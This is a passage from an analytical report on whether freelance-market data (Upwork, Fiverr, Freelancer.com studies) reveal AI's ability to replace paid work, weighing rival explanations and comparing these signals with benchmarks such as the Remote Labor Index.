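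Upwork's total GSV may also become less useful as a measure of freelance work. Upwork's Lifted subsidiary formally employs workers on behalf of other companies, and in November 2026 Upwork announced the purchase of WorkMotion, which does the same internationally. Upwork includes this business in GSV, so GSV could rise even if clients didn't hire more freelancers.

### How the companies explain the decline

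Fiverr and Upwork both lowered their 2026 revenue forecasts and gave AI as a reason. In July, Fiverr cut its forecast from $380–420 million to $356–372 million, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). In August, Upwork lowered the midpoint of its forecast from $775 million to $740 million. Its management blamed faster automation of simple work and a loss of visitors from Google, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026).

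These admissions look credible because they go against the companies' interests, but AI is also a convenient excuse for bad results. Because AI affects the whole industry, blaming it is less embarrassing than admitting that clients dislike the product or have moved to a rival. Blaming AI also fits the strategy both companies are pitching to investors, which is to give up small jobs and concentrate on large ones.

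"AI-related" can also refer to two different things. In its second-quarter results, Fiverr (2026) blamed "AI-related demand and traffic headwinds". If demand falls because AI can write product descriptions, that is evidence about AI's ability to do that work, but a fall in traffic because people ask a chatbot instead of searching Google is not.

In July, Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, said that demand had slowed in recent weeks, partly because of updates to language models. If he was right, the market responded very quickly to better AI. Testing his claim would require comparing weekly orders for specific tasks with the models' release dates. By the end of October, Kaufman was stressing the loss of search traffic instead: "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem". That explanation is more reassuring for investors, because a company can find new ways to attract clients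 but has no control over how well AI writes.

Management's forecasts have not been reliable either. In *Q3 2025 Upwork Inc Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Hayden Brown called the quarter a turning point and predicted that GSV growth would continue and accelerate in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, GSV was shrinking. In mid-2025, Fiverr (2025) said that AI was "unlocking opportunities across almost every discipline", although its number of buyers had fallen from 3.8 million to 3.4 million in a year.

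The companies also choose which figures to highlight. Upwork reported 132% growth in GSV from Business Plus, its plan for small and medium-sized businesses, but about 60% of the plan's clients had spent money on Upwork before using it, so some of the growth comes from existing clients changing plans. Fiverr's examples of rising interest in AI include a 49% increase in searches for AI voice agents, but searches don't measure spending.

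Upwork also changed the measure behind its headline AI figure. It reported that GSV from "AI-related work" grew by 53% in the third quarter of 2025 and by 22% in the second quarter of 2026. The 55% growth it reported for the third quarter of 2026 was for "AI-skilled talent", which describes the person doing the work rather than the work itself. The change from 22% to 55% therefore doesn't show that demand for AI work sped up.

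## What else could explain the changes?

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, and eight months into the fastest rise in US interest rates in about four decades. Companies that were cutting costs had good reason to buy less freelance writing, design and code, whether or not AI could do the work. Freelance sites were also changing their fees. Clients and freelancers soon began using AI to write the job posts and proposals that economists count.

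Another cause could explain the published results only if it hit the exposed types of work harder than the comparison group at about the time ChatGPT came out.

### The pandemic boom, interest rates and the technology slump

Many companies first hired remote freelancers during the pandemic, and some of that demand faded as offices reopened. The Federal Reserve also raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, which made it harder for start-ups to raise money. Start-ups buy a lot of web copy, app code and design. If they cut back while shops and dentists kept paying for data entry, a study comparing the two kinds of work would show an "AI effect" even if ChatGPT had not changed demand for either.

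The timing is some evidence against this explanation. An event study estimates the gap between exposed and unexposed work for each month before and after ChatGPT's release. Liu and colleagues found no significant gap in any month before the release, although US interest rates had risen by almost four percentage points by then. The gap appeared after the release and widened. But higher rates take time to affect spending, and technology layoffs peaked in January 2023, so the slump could still have coincided with ChatGPT's release.

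A placebo date checks whether a method finds an effect when nothing happened. Liu and his coauthors pretended that ChatGPT had come out on November 30, 2021, and found a 2% fall in posts, with a 95% interval from about −8% to +4%. So exposed work doesn't normally drop by a fifth in winter. The test can't rule out the slump of 2022 and 2023 as a cause, because that slump came later.

The same placebo test gave a 22% rise in the value of completed transactions. That rise was not statistically significant, but only because the series is so noisy. The 27% fall in transaction value after ChatGPT's release is therefore less reliable than the 20% fall in posts.

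The team also added control variables, including how often people searched Google for each skill. This barely changed the estimate, and they calculated that unmeasured influences would have to be at least five times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. These results are reassuring only if the controls are related to the slump. Searches for "copywriting" are a poor measure of start-up budgets, so adding them could leave the estimate unchanged even if the slump had caused the entire fall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of wider economic changes.

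Their results contain a hint of a general slump. When they used only exposed submarkets and projected the earlier trend forward, posts averaged roughly 26% to 29% below the projection over the nine months after release. The comparison with unexposed submarkets gives a drop of 20%. The samples differ, but the most likely reason for the larger figure is that unexposed work was also falling below its earlier trend.

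The best evidence against a temporary slump is that the gap between exposed and unexposed categories kept growing, even after the Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates in September 2024. Siddiq and Zhang estimate that demand in Upwork's most exposed categories fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed ones over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, but by 9.6% in the year to March 2026. Interest rates also can't easily explain why demand for translation fell more for Western European languages than for Arabic and Hebrew.

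A better test would compare places with and without access to AI. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the data protection authority. If Italian clients posted more writing jobs that month, relative to French clients, interest rates could not be the reason. But a month is short and people could get around the block, so finding no increase would be only weak evidence that AI had no effect.

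### Changes on the platforms

Freelance sites often change their own rules. Until May 2023, Upwork charged freelancers a fee of 20%, 10% or 5%, depending on how much they had earned from a client. It then switched to a flat 10%, which halved the fee on small one-off jobs and doubled it for freelancers who had earned the most from a client. The change is a poor explanation for a decline in small jobs, but it may have encouraged some freelancers and their long-standing clients to leave the site and arrange payment directly.

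When clients pay freelancers directly, posts and spending on the site fall although the freelancers are still doing the work. Liu and colleagues had no data on how else clients find workers, and the other studies of job posts lack this data too. To explain the results, direct payments would have to become more common for writing than for, say, video editing, and there is no obvious reason why they would. Bank records that include payments to individual freelancers could show whether they did.

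Changes in how platforms rank freelancers are a bigger problem for studies of pay and skill than for counts of posts, because they affect who gets a job rather than whether a client posts one. Galdin and Silbert (2025) note in *Making Talk Cheap* that Freelancer.com has changed its algorithm for ranking applicants over time. Siddiq and Zhang could not see the order in which Upwork showed freelancers to clients, so if Upwork began ranking experienced translators lower, clients could wrongly appear to care less about experience.

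A site can also choose to pursue larger clients, as Upwork and Fiverr have done. If it spends less on attracting small clients, the number of small jobs will fall even if AI can't do them. Following a fixed group of clients would remove this effect, because the site has already attracted them.

### Lost search traffic

Upwork's loss of referrals from Google is the hardest platform change to distinguish from AI doing the work. According to PYMNTS, changes to Google search have reduced these referrals, especially from searches that don't mention Upwork by name, and this has reduced the number of new clients. Chief executive Hayden Brown told analysts in August 2026 that the effect had not stabilized, and Upwork assumed in its forecast that it would get worse for the rest of the year. The company planned to spend another $5 million to $10 million on marketing in response.

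Someone who types "hire a logo designer" into Google is probably a new client with one small job. When a platform loses such clients, it has fewer clients overall, average spending per client rises, and simple work shrinks faster than complex work. We would expect the same pattern if AI were taking over simple jobs.

Upwork's figures suggest that automation of simple work explains only part of the decline. The company had classed about 10% of its GSV as more exposed to AI. If that work shrank by about a third while the rest held steady, it could account for the 3.6% fall in GSV in the second quarter of 2026. But Upwork later reported third-quarter GSV of $914 million, about 10% less than a year earlier, and the more exposed work would have had to disappear completely to account for that drop. Either AI is now replacing work that Upwork had considered safer, or something else is reducing demand.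 Other possible causes are lost traffic and a weak labor market, which Upwork assumed in its August forecast would not improve.

Data on individual clients could separate these causes. If AI has learned to write product descriptions, existing Upwork clients should stop ordering them, as well as new ones. If Google is the cause, existing clients should keep ordering as before, while the number of new clients falls in every category, including photography. Upwork has these data but doesn't publish them.

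The loss of search traffic in 2026 affects only the recent figures, so it can't explain why writing jobs fell in 2023. But the recent figures are the ones anyone tracking current AI would want to use.

### When AI writes the job posts

*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which a large online labor market offered AI-written first drafts of job posts to randomly chosen new clients. The sample was 181,962 clients who registered in June or July 2023, according to an earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024). Clients in the treatment group could describe the job in a sentence or two and let a language model write the post, and about three-quarters accepted.

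Clients who were offered AI help writing a job post were 19% more likely to publish one and spent 44% less time writing it, but they hired no more people. The extra posts came from clients who were less serious about hiring. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that the AI-written posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. That roughly offsets the increase in posts, since 1.19 × 0.85 is about 1.01.

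If every new client began using such a tool while their real demand fell by 16%, they would still publish the same number of posts. The effect should be smaller for experienced clients, who already published 92% of the posts they started, compared with 25% for first-time clients. The tool could increase experienced clients' posts by at most 9% unless it also led them to start more.

AI-written posts add to the total, so they can't explain a fall in posts and may hide one. Counting only posts that lead to a payment would largely solve this problem.

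The AI-written drafts were also more generic than posts that clients wrote themselves, and the tool suggested a job category and a list of skills. Researchers who sort posts by skill tag would partly be measuring which skills a language model lists for a web developer. If a site changes its model, one type of work may appear to shrink and another to grow even though clients want the same things as before.

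### When AI writes the proposals

Freelancers' proposals have changed even more. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score each proposal's relevance to its job post from 0 to 18, and click records to estimate how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal.

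Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and clients rewarded them for it. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, this had fallen to about $15. The scores had also become more spread out, so the value of one extra point fell even more steeply, by almost two-thirds, from about $9.20 to $3.30. Among proposals that freelancers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

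The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by only about 3%. Bids per post are therefore an even worse guide to demand than they were in 2023. Applications are rising in ordinary hiring too. Cui, Dias and Ye note that LinkedIn reported a 45% annual increase in 2025.

To isolate the effect of worse proposals, Galdin and Silbert modeled Freelancer.com as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, average pay fell by 5% and the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 1.5%. Clients hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

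In this simulation, AI writes cover letters but no code, yet someone looking only at pay, or at how well the best freelancers were doing, might conclude that it had learned to program. The average winning bid on the real site fell by 4.6%, from $113 to $108, close to the simulated fall in pay. The match is rough because real proposals still carried some information, but it shows that a price drop of this size need not come from AI's ability to code.

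Strong freelancers' lead in Siddiq and Zhang's study could also have narrowed because proposals became less informative. But clients who can't trust proposals should rely more on track records. They did on Freelancer.com, where the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation score rose from about $28 to $46. Siddiq and Zhang found the opposite on Upwork, where reputation became a weaker predictor of demand in exposed categories. The two studies cover different work and use different measures, but their conflicting results are another reason to doubt that clients in general have stopped caring who does the job.

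AI help with writing doesn't always make applications less informative. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labor market. Those who got writing help were 8% more likely to find work, and the researchers found no evidence that the help had removed a useful signal. The difference may be because a résumé isn't written for a particular job. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, clients paid extra for tailored proposals but not for ones that were merely well written.

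### How much depends on the comparison group?

Qiao and colleagues compared every market with construction design, and their results show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. Relative to construction design, completed jobs from January 2022 to October 2023 fell by 24% in business writing and 18% in language tutoring and interpretation, but rose by between 6% and 29% in the other nine of the 11 markets studied.

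So many gains at once again suggest that construction design was shrinking. Because all 11 estimates use the same comparison group, we can easily work out what the team would have found with a different one:

| Comparison group | Business writing | Data mining and management |
|---|---|---|
| Construction design (as published) | −24% | +23% |
| Marketing and brand strategy | −28% | +16% |
| Financial planning | −35% | +5% |
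| Photography | −41% | −4% |

The fall in writing survives every choice, although its size varies from 24% to 41%. The gain in data mining does not.

The weighting method that roughly halved Qiao and colleagues' main estimates is a version of synthetic control, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of unaffected units. Suppose a translator gets 10, 12 and 11 jobs in the three months before ChatGPT. One designer gets 8, 12 and 10, and another gets 12 in every month. The designers' average matches the translator's count in each month, so their average after ChatGPT's release estimates how many jobs the translator would have got without it.

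This was a useful check on whether Qiao and colleagues had picked comparable people, but everyone in the mix was still a construction designer, so no weighting could correct for a slump in building work. A mix of freelancers from many markets would be much better.

The timing also raises doubts about the gains. Translators' losses grew from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% in October, as we would expect if clients were gradually adopting ChatGPT. Web developers' gains appeared at nearly full size in January and then hardly changed. Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because developers could use ChatGPT immediately. But a single drop in construction design would also produce this pattern, and the team left out November and December 2022, when such a drop might have been visible.

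### Passing a pre-trend test is not enough

Siddiq and Zhang ran a pre-trend test, the usual check for parallel trends. They measured the gap in demand in each of six quarters, relative to the last quarter before ChatGPT's release. Differences as large as the ones they found would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the trends were parallel, so demand passes the test.

But the differences were typically about a quarter as large as the estimated effect (a root mean square of 0.0176, compared with 0.0725). The importance of price as a predictor of demand failed the same test, although its earlier differences were only about a seventh as large as its estimated effect. Statistical significance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether earlier trends matter, so Siddiq and Zhang also report the sizes.

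A small drift can add up over a long study. If exposed work had been losing ground by 0.0045 a quarter since early 2021, the typical difference before ChatGPT would have been about as large as it actually was. If that drift had continued until March 2026, it would have produced an apparent effect of about 0.047, two-thirds of the estimate. Differences that went up and down would not add up like this, but the typical size of the actual differences is not enough to tell whether they drifted or fluctuated.

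One remedy is to allow each market its own trend. When Qiao and colleagues did this, the estimated fall in translators' jobs shrank from 9.0% to 6.2%, and the estimated rise in web developers' jobs shrank from 6.4% to 4.3%. But this can also remove part of AI's effect, because an effect that grows steadily as people adopt AI looks a lot like a trend.

Shuffling tests have a similar weakness if researchers shuffle the wrong thing. Siddiq and Zhang's main analysis treats 49,610 freelancers as separate evidence, but their exposure scores differ only between 102 types of work, and a bad year for translation affects thousands of translators at once. When they shuffled the scores between types of work, the p-values for their four predictors of demand rose from below 0.01 to between 0.011 and 0.061. Liu and colleagues shuffled individual monthly observations instead of whole submarkets. This breaks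 up the long swings in real submarkets, so it probably makes the true result look more unusual than it is.

### AI is changing the comparison groups too

If AI reduces exposed work by 30% and work in the comparison group by 10%, a study will estimate a relative fall of 1 − 0.70/0.90, or about 22%. If much better AI later reduces exposed work by 50% and the comparison group by 35%, the estimate will be about 23%. It hardly changes because AI has also reduced work in the comparison group.

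Freelancers who switch fields cause a related problem. A copywriter who moves into data entry doesn't change the number of data entry jobs but makes them harder to win. Studies of earnings can underestimate AI's effect as a result, because the supposedly unaffected freelancers are losing work to people whom AI displaced. Counts of job posts are much less affected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results on bids include the effects of such moves.

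Old exposure scores add to the problem. Liu's team used scores from 2023, and their estimates ranged from 18% to 20% when they slightly moved the line between exposed and unexposed work. That check covers borderline cases, but not whole categories of work that only newer models can do. Researchers could rescore the categories with a current model, but they would already know which ones had declined. Publishing new scores regularly, before the demand data come in, would be better.

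All the studies of ChatGPT also share one release date. Even if demand for writing fell on ten more sites, the cause could still be that winter's layoffs and rising interest rates. GPT-4's release, which Qiao and colleagues also tested, came three and a half months later, too soon to be a separate test. The evidence would be more convincing if tools for different tasks came out in different years and demand for each task fell soon after its tool appeared.

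### Which results survive?

The fall in demand for freelance writing appeared on more than one site and with many comparison groups, was absent on placebo dates, and continued long after the technology slump. No rival explanation considered here accounts for all of these findings. The evidence for a fall in demand for translation is nearly as strong. The size of both effects is much less certain, and the usual estimate of 20% to 30% for writing could be off by ten percentage points or more in either direction.

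The reported gains for web developers and other freelancers are unreliable because they depend on construction design. The evidence also doesn't support any firm conclusion about programming or images in 2023. Bids per post did rise, but AI-written proposals may explain much of the increase. They could also explain the changes in pay and in the value of skill. The fall in Upwork's total spending in 2026 probably has several causes, and public data can't separate them.

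| Rival explanation | Pattern it would produce | Test that would separate it from AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Technology slump, higher interest rates | Start-ups buy less writing, code and design | Compare clients in other industries; check whether demand recovers |
| End of the pandemic boom | Remote work falls while in-person work recovers | Use several comparison groups and data from before 2020 |
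| Fee or ranking changes | A sudden shift on one site, or in who wins jobs | Compare sites that made no change |
| Work moving off the site | Posts fall but freelancers keep the work | Track direct payments to freelancers |
| Lost search traffic | New clients fall in every category | Follow clients who joined earlier |
| AI-written job posts | More posts but no more hires | Count paid jobs |
| AI-written proposals | More bids, lower pay, less advantage for strong freelancers | Check whether freelancers with strong track records keep their lead |
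| AI affecting the comparison group | The estimate stalls as AI improves | Update exposure scores before seeing demand |
| A single release date | Every site shows a change at once | Use tools for different tasks with different release dates |

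## What do these signals show that benchmarks do not, and the reverse?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the benchmark that most resembles a freelance market. It tests AI systems on real freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid someone to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, or at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

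The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best rate rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 41.3% by November 2026.

### Which projects are in the index?

Upwork sorts its work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues dropped those that require physical work, teamwork or contact with the client, such as photography, project management and customer service. They also dropped work that takes a long time to judge, such as search engine optimization, and work that evaluators can't view in a web browser, such as desktop software.

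The team then hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. A few dozen more projects came from commissions and from people who had published suitable work online. After removing projects that were incomplete or impossible to display, the team had 240 in 23 categories. The most common categories included video, graphic design, 3D modeling, game development, audio and architecture.

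Each project has a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work. One project was for five short animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was for six furniture layouts for an apartment. According to the freelancers, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

The RLI also excludes content writing, business writing and copywriting, because AI could already do many content writing projects and including them would have revealed little about further progress. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it means the RLI can't be used to check the fall in demand for writing, which is the best-supported finding from job posts. It also means the automation rate is not the share of Upwork jobs that AI can do.

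The RLI left out writing, which made a noticeable difference when scores were low. Content writing was 1.84% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2025. If the RLI had included it in that proportion and AI had completed all of it, the top score at launch would have been about 4.3% instead of 2.5%.

The freelancers' choice of samples may also have made the test harder. People who sell examples of their work probably choose good ones, and these freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues checked that the projects took about as long as jobs in a random sample of 275 from Upwork, but they had no similar check on quality.

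### How people grade the work

An evaluator reads the brief, opens the AI's files and the professional's, and judges the AI's work as worse and unacceptable to a reasonable client, as good and acceptable, or better. The last two verdicts count as successes. Two or three people grade each project, taking 11.4 minutes on average, and the majority decides. The team had tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

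Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, since both would reject nearly every project.

The team's audits are better evidence that the grading was accurate. The researchers rechecked every piece of AI work the evaluators had passed. They also regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. But that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the top score at the time.

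The three verdicts also leave out work that is worse than the professional's but good enough for a client with a small budget. Evaluators would probably fail it, even though a freelancer could lose the job to it.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists automation rates without confidence intervals. The published scores all match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so readers can calculate rough intervals by treating the projects as a random sample of similar work. The November score comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

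| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Successes out of 240 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2% to 8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35% to 48% |

Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score corresponds to 35 successes, and failing all 22 missing projects would have lowered it to 14.6%. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026), which would have let the team finish the test. The final score of 15.8% is consistent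 with three successes on the remaining 22 projects.

Scores rose because the testing conditions improved as well as the models. In February, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organization Epoch AI, argued that the original tests probably understated AI's capability. Models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, for some projects, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent also critiqued each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

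But more time and software can't explain most of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only 3.75%. The critic may have helped more, and Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models tested in July. Running an old model with the new tools and budget would show how much they matter.

The most recent jump is too large to be chance. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, which scored 17.9%, 20.8% and 21.3% in Anthropic's comparison. The differences between those three could easily be chance.

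A single score gives little information about which tasks AI can do, and category scores are imprecise because the RLI has only about ten projects per category on average. If AI completed four out of ten architecture projects, the 95% interval for architecture would run from about 17% to 69%. Estimates for narrow categories of job posts are imprecise for the same reason.

### An automated judge was too generous

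Grading one system on the RLI takes people roughly 90 to 140 hours. To save time, the team behind the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted it to pass about 3% of the work of four earlier systems, in line with the 3.3% that people had passed. They then tried it on two newer models:

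| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, so it could still help show which of two models is better. But anyone who relied on its scores would have concluded that AI could do almost a fifth of the projects months before it could.

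In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety points out that a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws, and AI agents are still weak at using such software.

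A client who looked only at the picture would also have missed the problem, so market data have a similar weakness. When a client accepts AI's work and stops hiring, we learn that the work was good enough to satisfy that client, and clients are easier to satisfy when they can't check the work.

### Longer projects were not harder

Some researchers summarize an AI system's ability by the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Center for AI Safety found that this measure doesn't work on the RLI, where success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer.

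The reason seems to be that different things are difficult for people and for AI. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled professional, but current systems can't do it well. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, while AI may finish in minutes. There were few successes, especially after dividing the projects by length, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The freelancers also reported their own hours, and about 16% of projects have no figure.

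In job posts, by contrast, Teutloff and colleagues estimated that demand for the types of work ChatGPT could most easily replace, mainly writing and translation, fell most for jobs of up to three weeks. The RLI leaves out most writing, so the results don't contradict each other. But if length matters little to whether AI succeeds, clients may have used AI for short jobs first because it was easy to try on them and the results were easy to check. The pattern in job posts would then reflect adoption more than capability.

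### An earlier test on freelance jobs

Before the RLI, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark also used freelance work. Released in February 2025, it contains 1,488 software jobs from Upwork, for which the client had paid a total of $1 million. In some, the AI had to fix bugs or add features, and automated tests checked whether the resulting software worked. In others, it had to choose the best of several freelancers' proposals. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded at jobs worth about $400,000.

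That total overstates how well AI could do freelance programming. More than half of the available money was for choosing between proposals, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 26% of the coding jobs in the public set. All the jobs came from one company, Expensify, whose code is public, so later models may have seen the solutions during training, and SWE-Lancer is now mainly of historical interest.

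The share of projects that AI completes can differ from its share of their dollar value. Manus completed 2.5% of the RLI's projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2% of the total. Platform data have the same ambiguity, because AI could take over many small jobs with little effect on total spending.

### Are freelance jobs as self-contained as the test?

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents (Mercor's benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks) is that the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. People in ordinary jobs often have to find out what their boss wants, ask questions, follow company policy and respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore argue that even very high scores would not mean AI could replace whole professions, and that workers would instead spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning,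 delegating and checking.

They accept that this is less of a problem for freelance work, which comes with less context. Scale AI says it chose freelance projects because they are complete and have a clear brief and price.

But real freelance jobs are messier than the RLI's versions. The freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the work, and the researchers asked for anything missing, so a brief may include details that the freelancer originally had to get from the client. The RLI also excludes open-ended jobs, although 39% of the Upwork contracts in Siddiq and Zhang's study were hourly. These choices probably make AI look more useful to clients than it is.

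The lack of feedback, by contrast, can make a benchmark understate what AI can do. A client can ask for changes, and an AI that gets the colors wrong might easily fix them when told. Upwork tested this in November 2025 with UpBench, a benchmark of more than 300 simple fixed-price jobs from its site. Experienced freelancers listed what each client would require and told AI agents where they had fallen short, and the agents tried again. Upwork reported that human help increased completion rates by up to 70%.

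That figure is a relative increase, such as from 30% to 51%, and the largest Upwork found. Some of the gain may have come from having a second try, and the freelancers based their advice on the same requirements used for grading. Upwork also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, a client who can describe what is wrong may get acceptable work from an AI that would fail the RLI.

For comparison, Epoch has tested AI on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects that required the AI to gather context and use Epoch's tools. The leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, including credit for partly finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met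 the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Fable 5.2 matches professionals on 41% of the RLI's freelance projects but does not meet the standard for Epoch's staff work. Epoch is a single employer and its scoring differs from the RLI's, so we can't conclude much from the size of the gap. The direction of the gap fits Kharazian's argument that AI will replace freelancers' separate tasks before it replaces employees. The gap is also a reason not to treat a fall in freelance demand as evidence that AI can do the corresponding job inside a company.

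### Strengths and blind spots

| | Freelance market data | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A client no longer pays a person | An evaluator or automatic test passes the work |
| Which AI is responsible | Usually unknown | A named system |
| Which tasks are covered | Remote work that clients buy | Work that researchers can set and grade |
| Main source of error | Other causes of falling demand | Unrepresentative tasks, leaked answers, bad grading |
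| Systems not yet released | No evidence | Developers and invited testers can measure them |
| When the evidence runs out | When few job posts remain | When scores approach 100% |

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. The top score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5% on a revised version by September. Researchers can respond by writing harder tasks, but they cannot make clients in online labor markets post jobs they no longer need.

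### What markets add

The clearest advantage of market data is that clients apply their own standards. RLI evaluators have to imagine a reasonable client, but real clients know how much quality they need and how they would use the result. Some will accept a mediocre logo, and others will reject an excellent one because they dislike the color. But when a client doesn't post a job, we can't tell which standard they applied or whether they used AI at all.

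Clients also consider the cost of AI. Mazeika and colleagues try to account for this with autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the RLI's projects if the cheapest successful method is used for each one. Because the set of projects never changes, autoflation avoids the composition effects that make average freelance prices misleading. But it assumes the client knows in advance which projects AI will complete.

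The cost of failed attempts hardly mattered in 2025, when an attempt cost $2.34 on average, but it matters more now that budgets are larger. Suppose an AI attempt costs $50, a freelancer charges $200, and AI succeeds 15.8% of the time. The autoflation formula, which counts the cost of AI only when it succeeds, gives an average cost of about $176, a saving of 12%. But a client who has to try AI first and hire a freelancer after each failure would pay about $218 on average, 9% more than hiring the freelancer directly, even before counting the time spent checking the AI's work. With a success rate of 41.3%, the client would pay about $167, so trying AI first would save money if checking cost less than about $33.

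Another advantage of a freelance market is that clients post new jobs every day, so there is no fixed set of test questions that could leak. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train AI to do well on particular benchmarks, much as schools teach to a test. The RLI limits this risk by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private and blocking some websites where the finished work appears. In a market, if a developer trained a model specifically to write product descriptions and clients then stopped hiring people to write them, the model would still have learned to do useful work.

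Markets can also reveal kinds of work that didn't exist when researchers designed a benchmark. Clark wonders whether people will find enough new tasks to replace those that AI takes over. Researchers can't answer this with a fixed set of projects, but new categories of job posts could help. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to do new jobs too. If so, new types of work might appear in job posts only briefly before AI took them over.

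### Work that benchmarks don't cover

Market data may be most useful for tasks that no benchmark covers. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, matches 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. It counts a task as covered if at least five benchmark questions correspond to it. Only 924 tasks, or about 5%, are covered, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task.

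The map exaggerates the gap. Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, so some uncovered tasks may be ones AI already does well. It also required benchmarks other than its own to have at least 25 public tasks. The RLI has only ten, so it would not qualify. Mercor describes the results as provisional. It also creates benchmarks and recruits experts to work on them, so it benefits if people think more are needed.

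Freelance markets can fill only part of this gap. Benchmarks cover just 12 of the 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners, but much of what nurses and surgeons do will never appear on Upwork. Freelance data is more promising for office work. Mercor finds that benchmarks cover many of the tasks of lawyers but very few of those of legal secretaries, although AI could affect both jobs to a similar degree. Clients hire freelancers to format documents, transcribe recordings and manage calendars, so platform data might show progress on these tasks that benchmarks miss.

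### What benchmarks add

A benchmark can connect a result to a particular AI system. If posts for logo design fall in November, clients may be using that month's best model, an older and cheaper one, or a design app that uses several models. On the RLI, researchers can give different models the same brief, files and software, and see which does better. They can also repeat the test with a larger budget or without the critic to see how each change affects the result.

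A model can also change while keeping the same name. When Fable 5 returned after the government restrictions, it had a new safety filter that sent some harmless programming requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored about ten percentage points lower on a coding benchmark than in June, while its results on professional services tasks hardly changed. If evaluators ran the last 22 RLI projects after the return, Fable 5's final score combines results from two slightly different systems.

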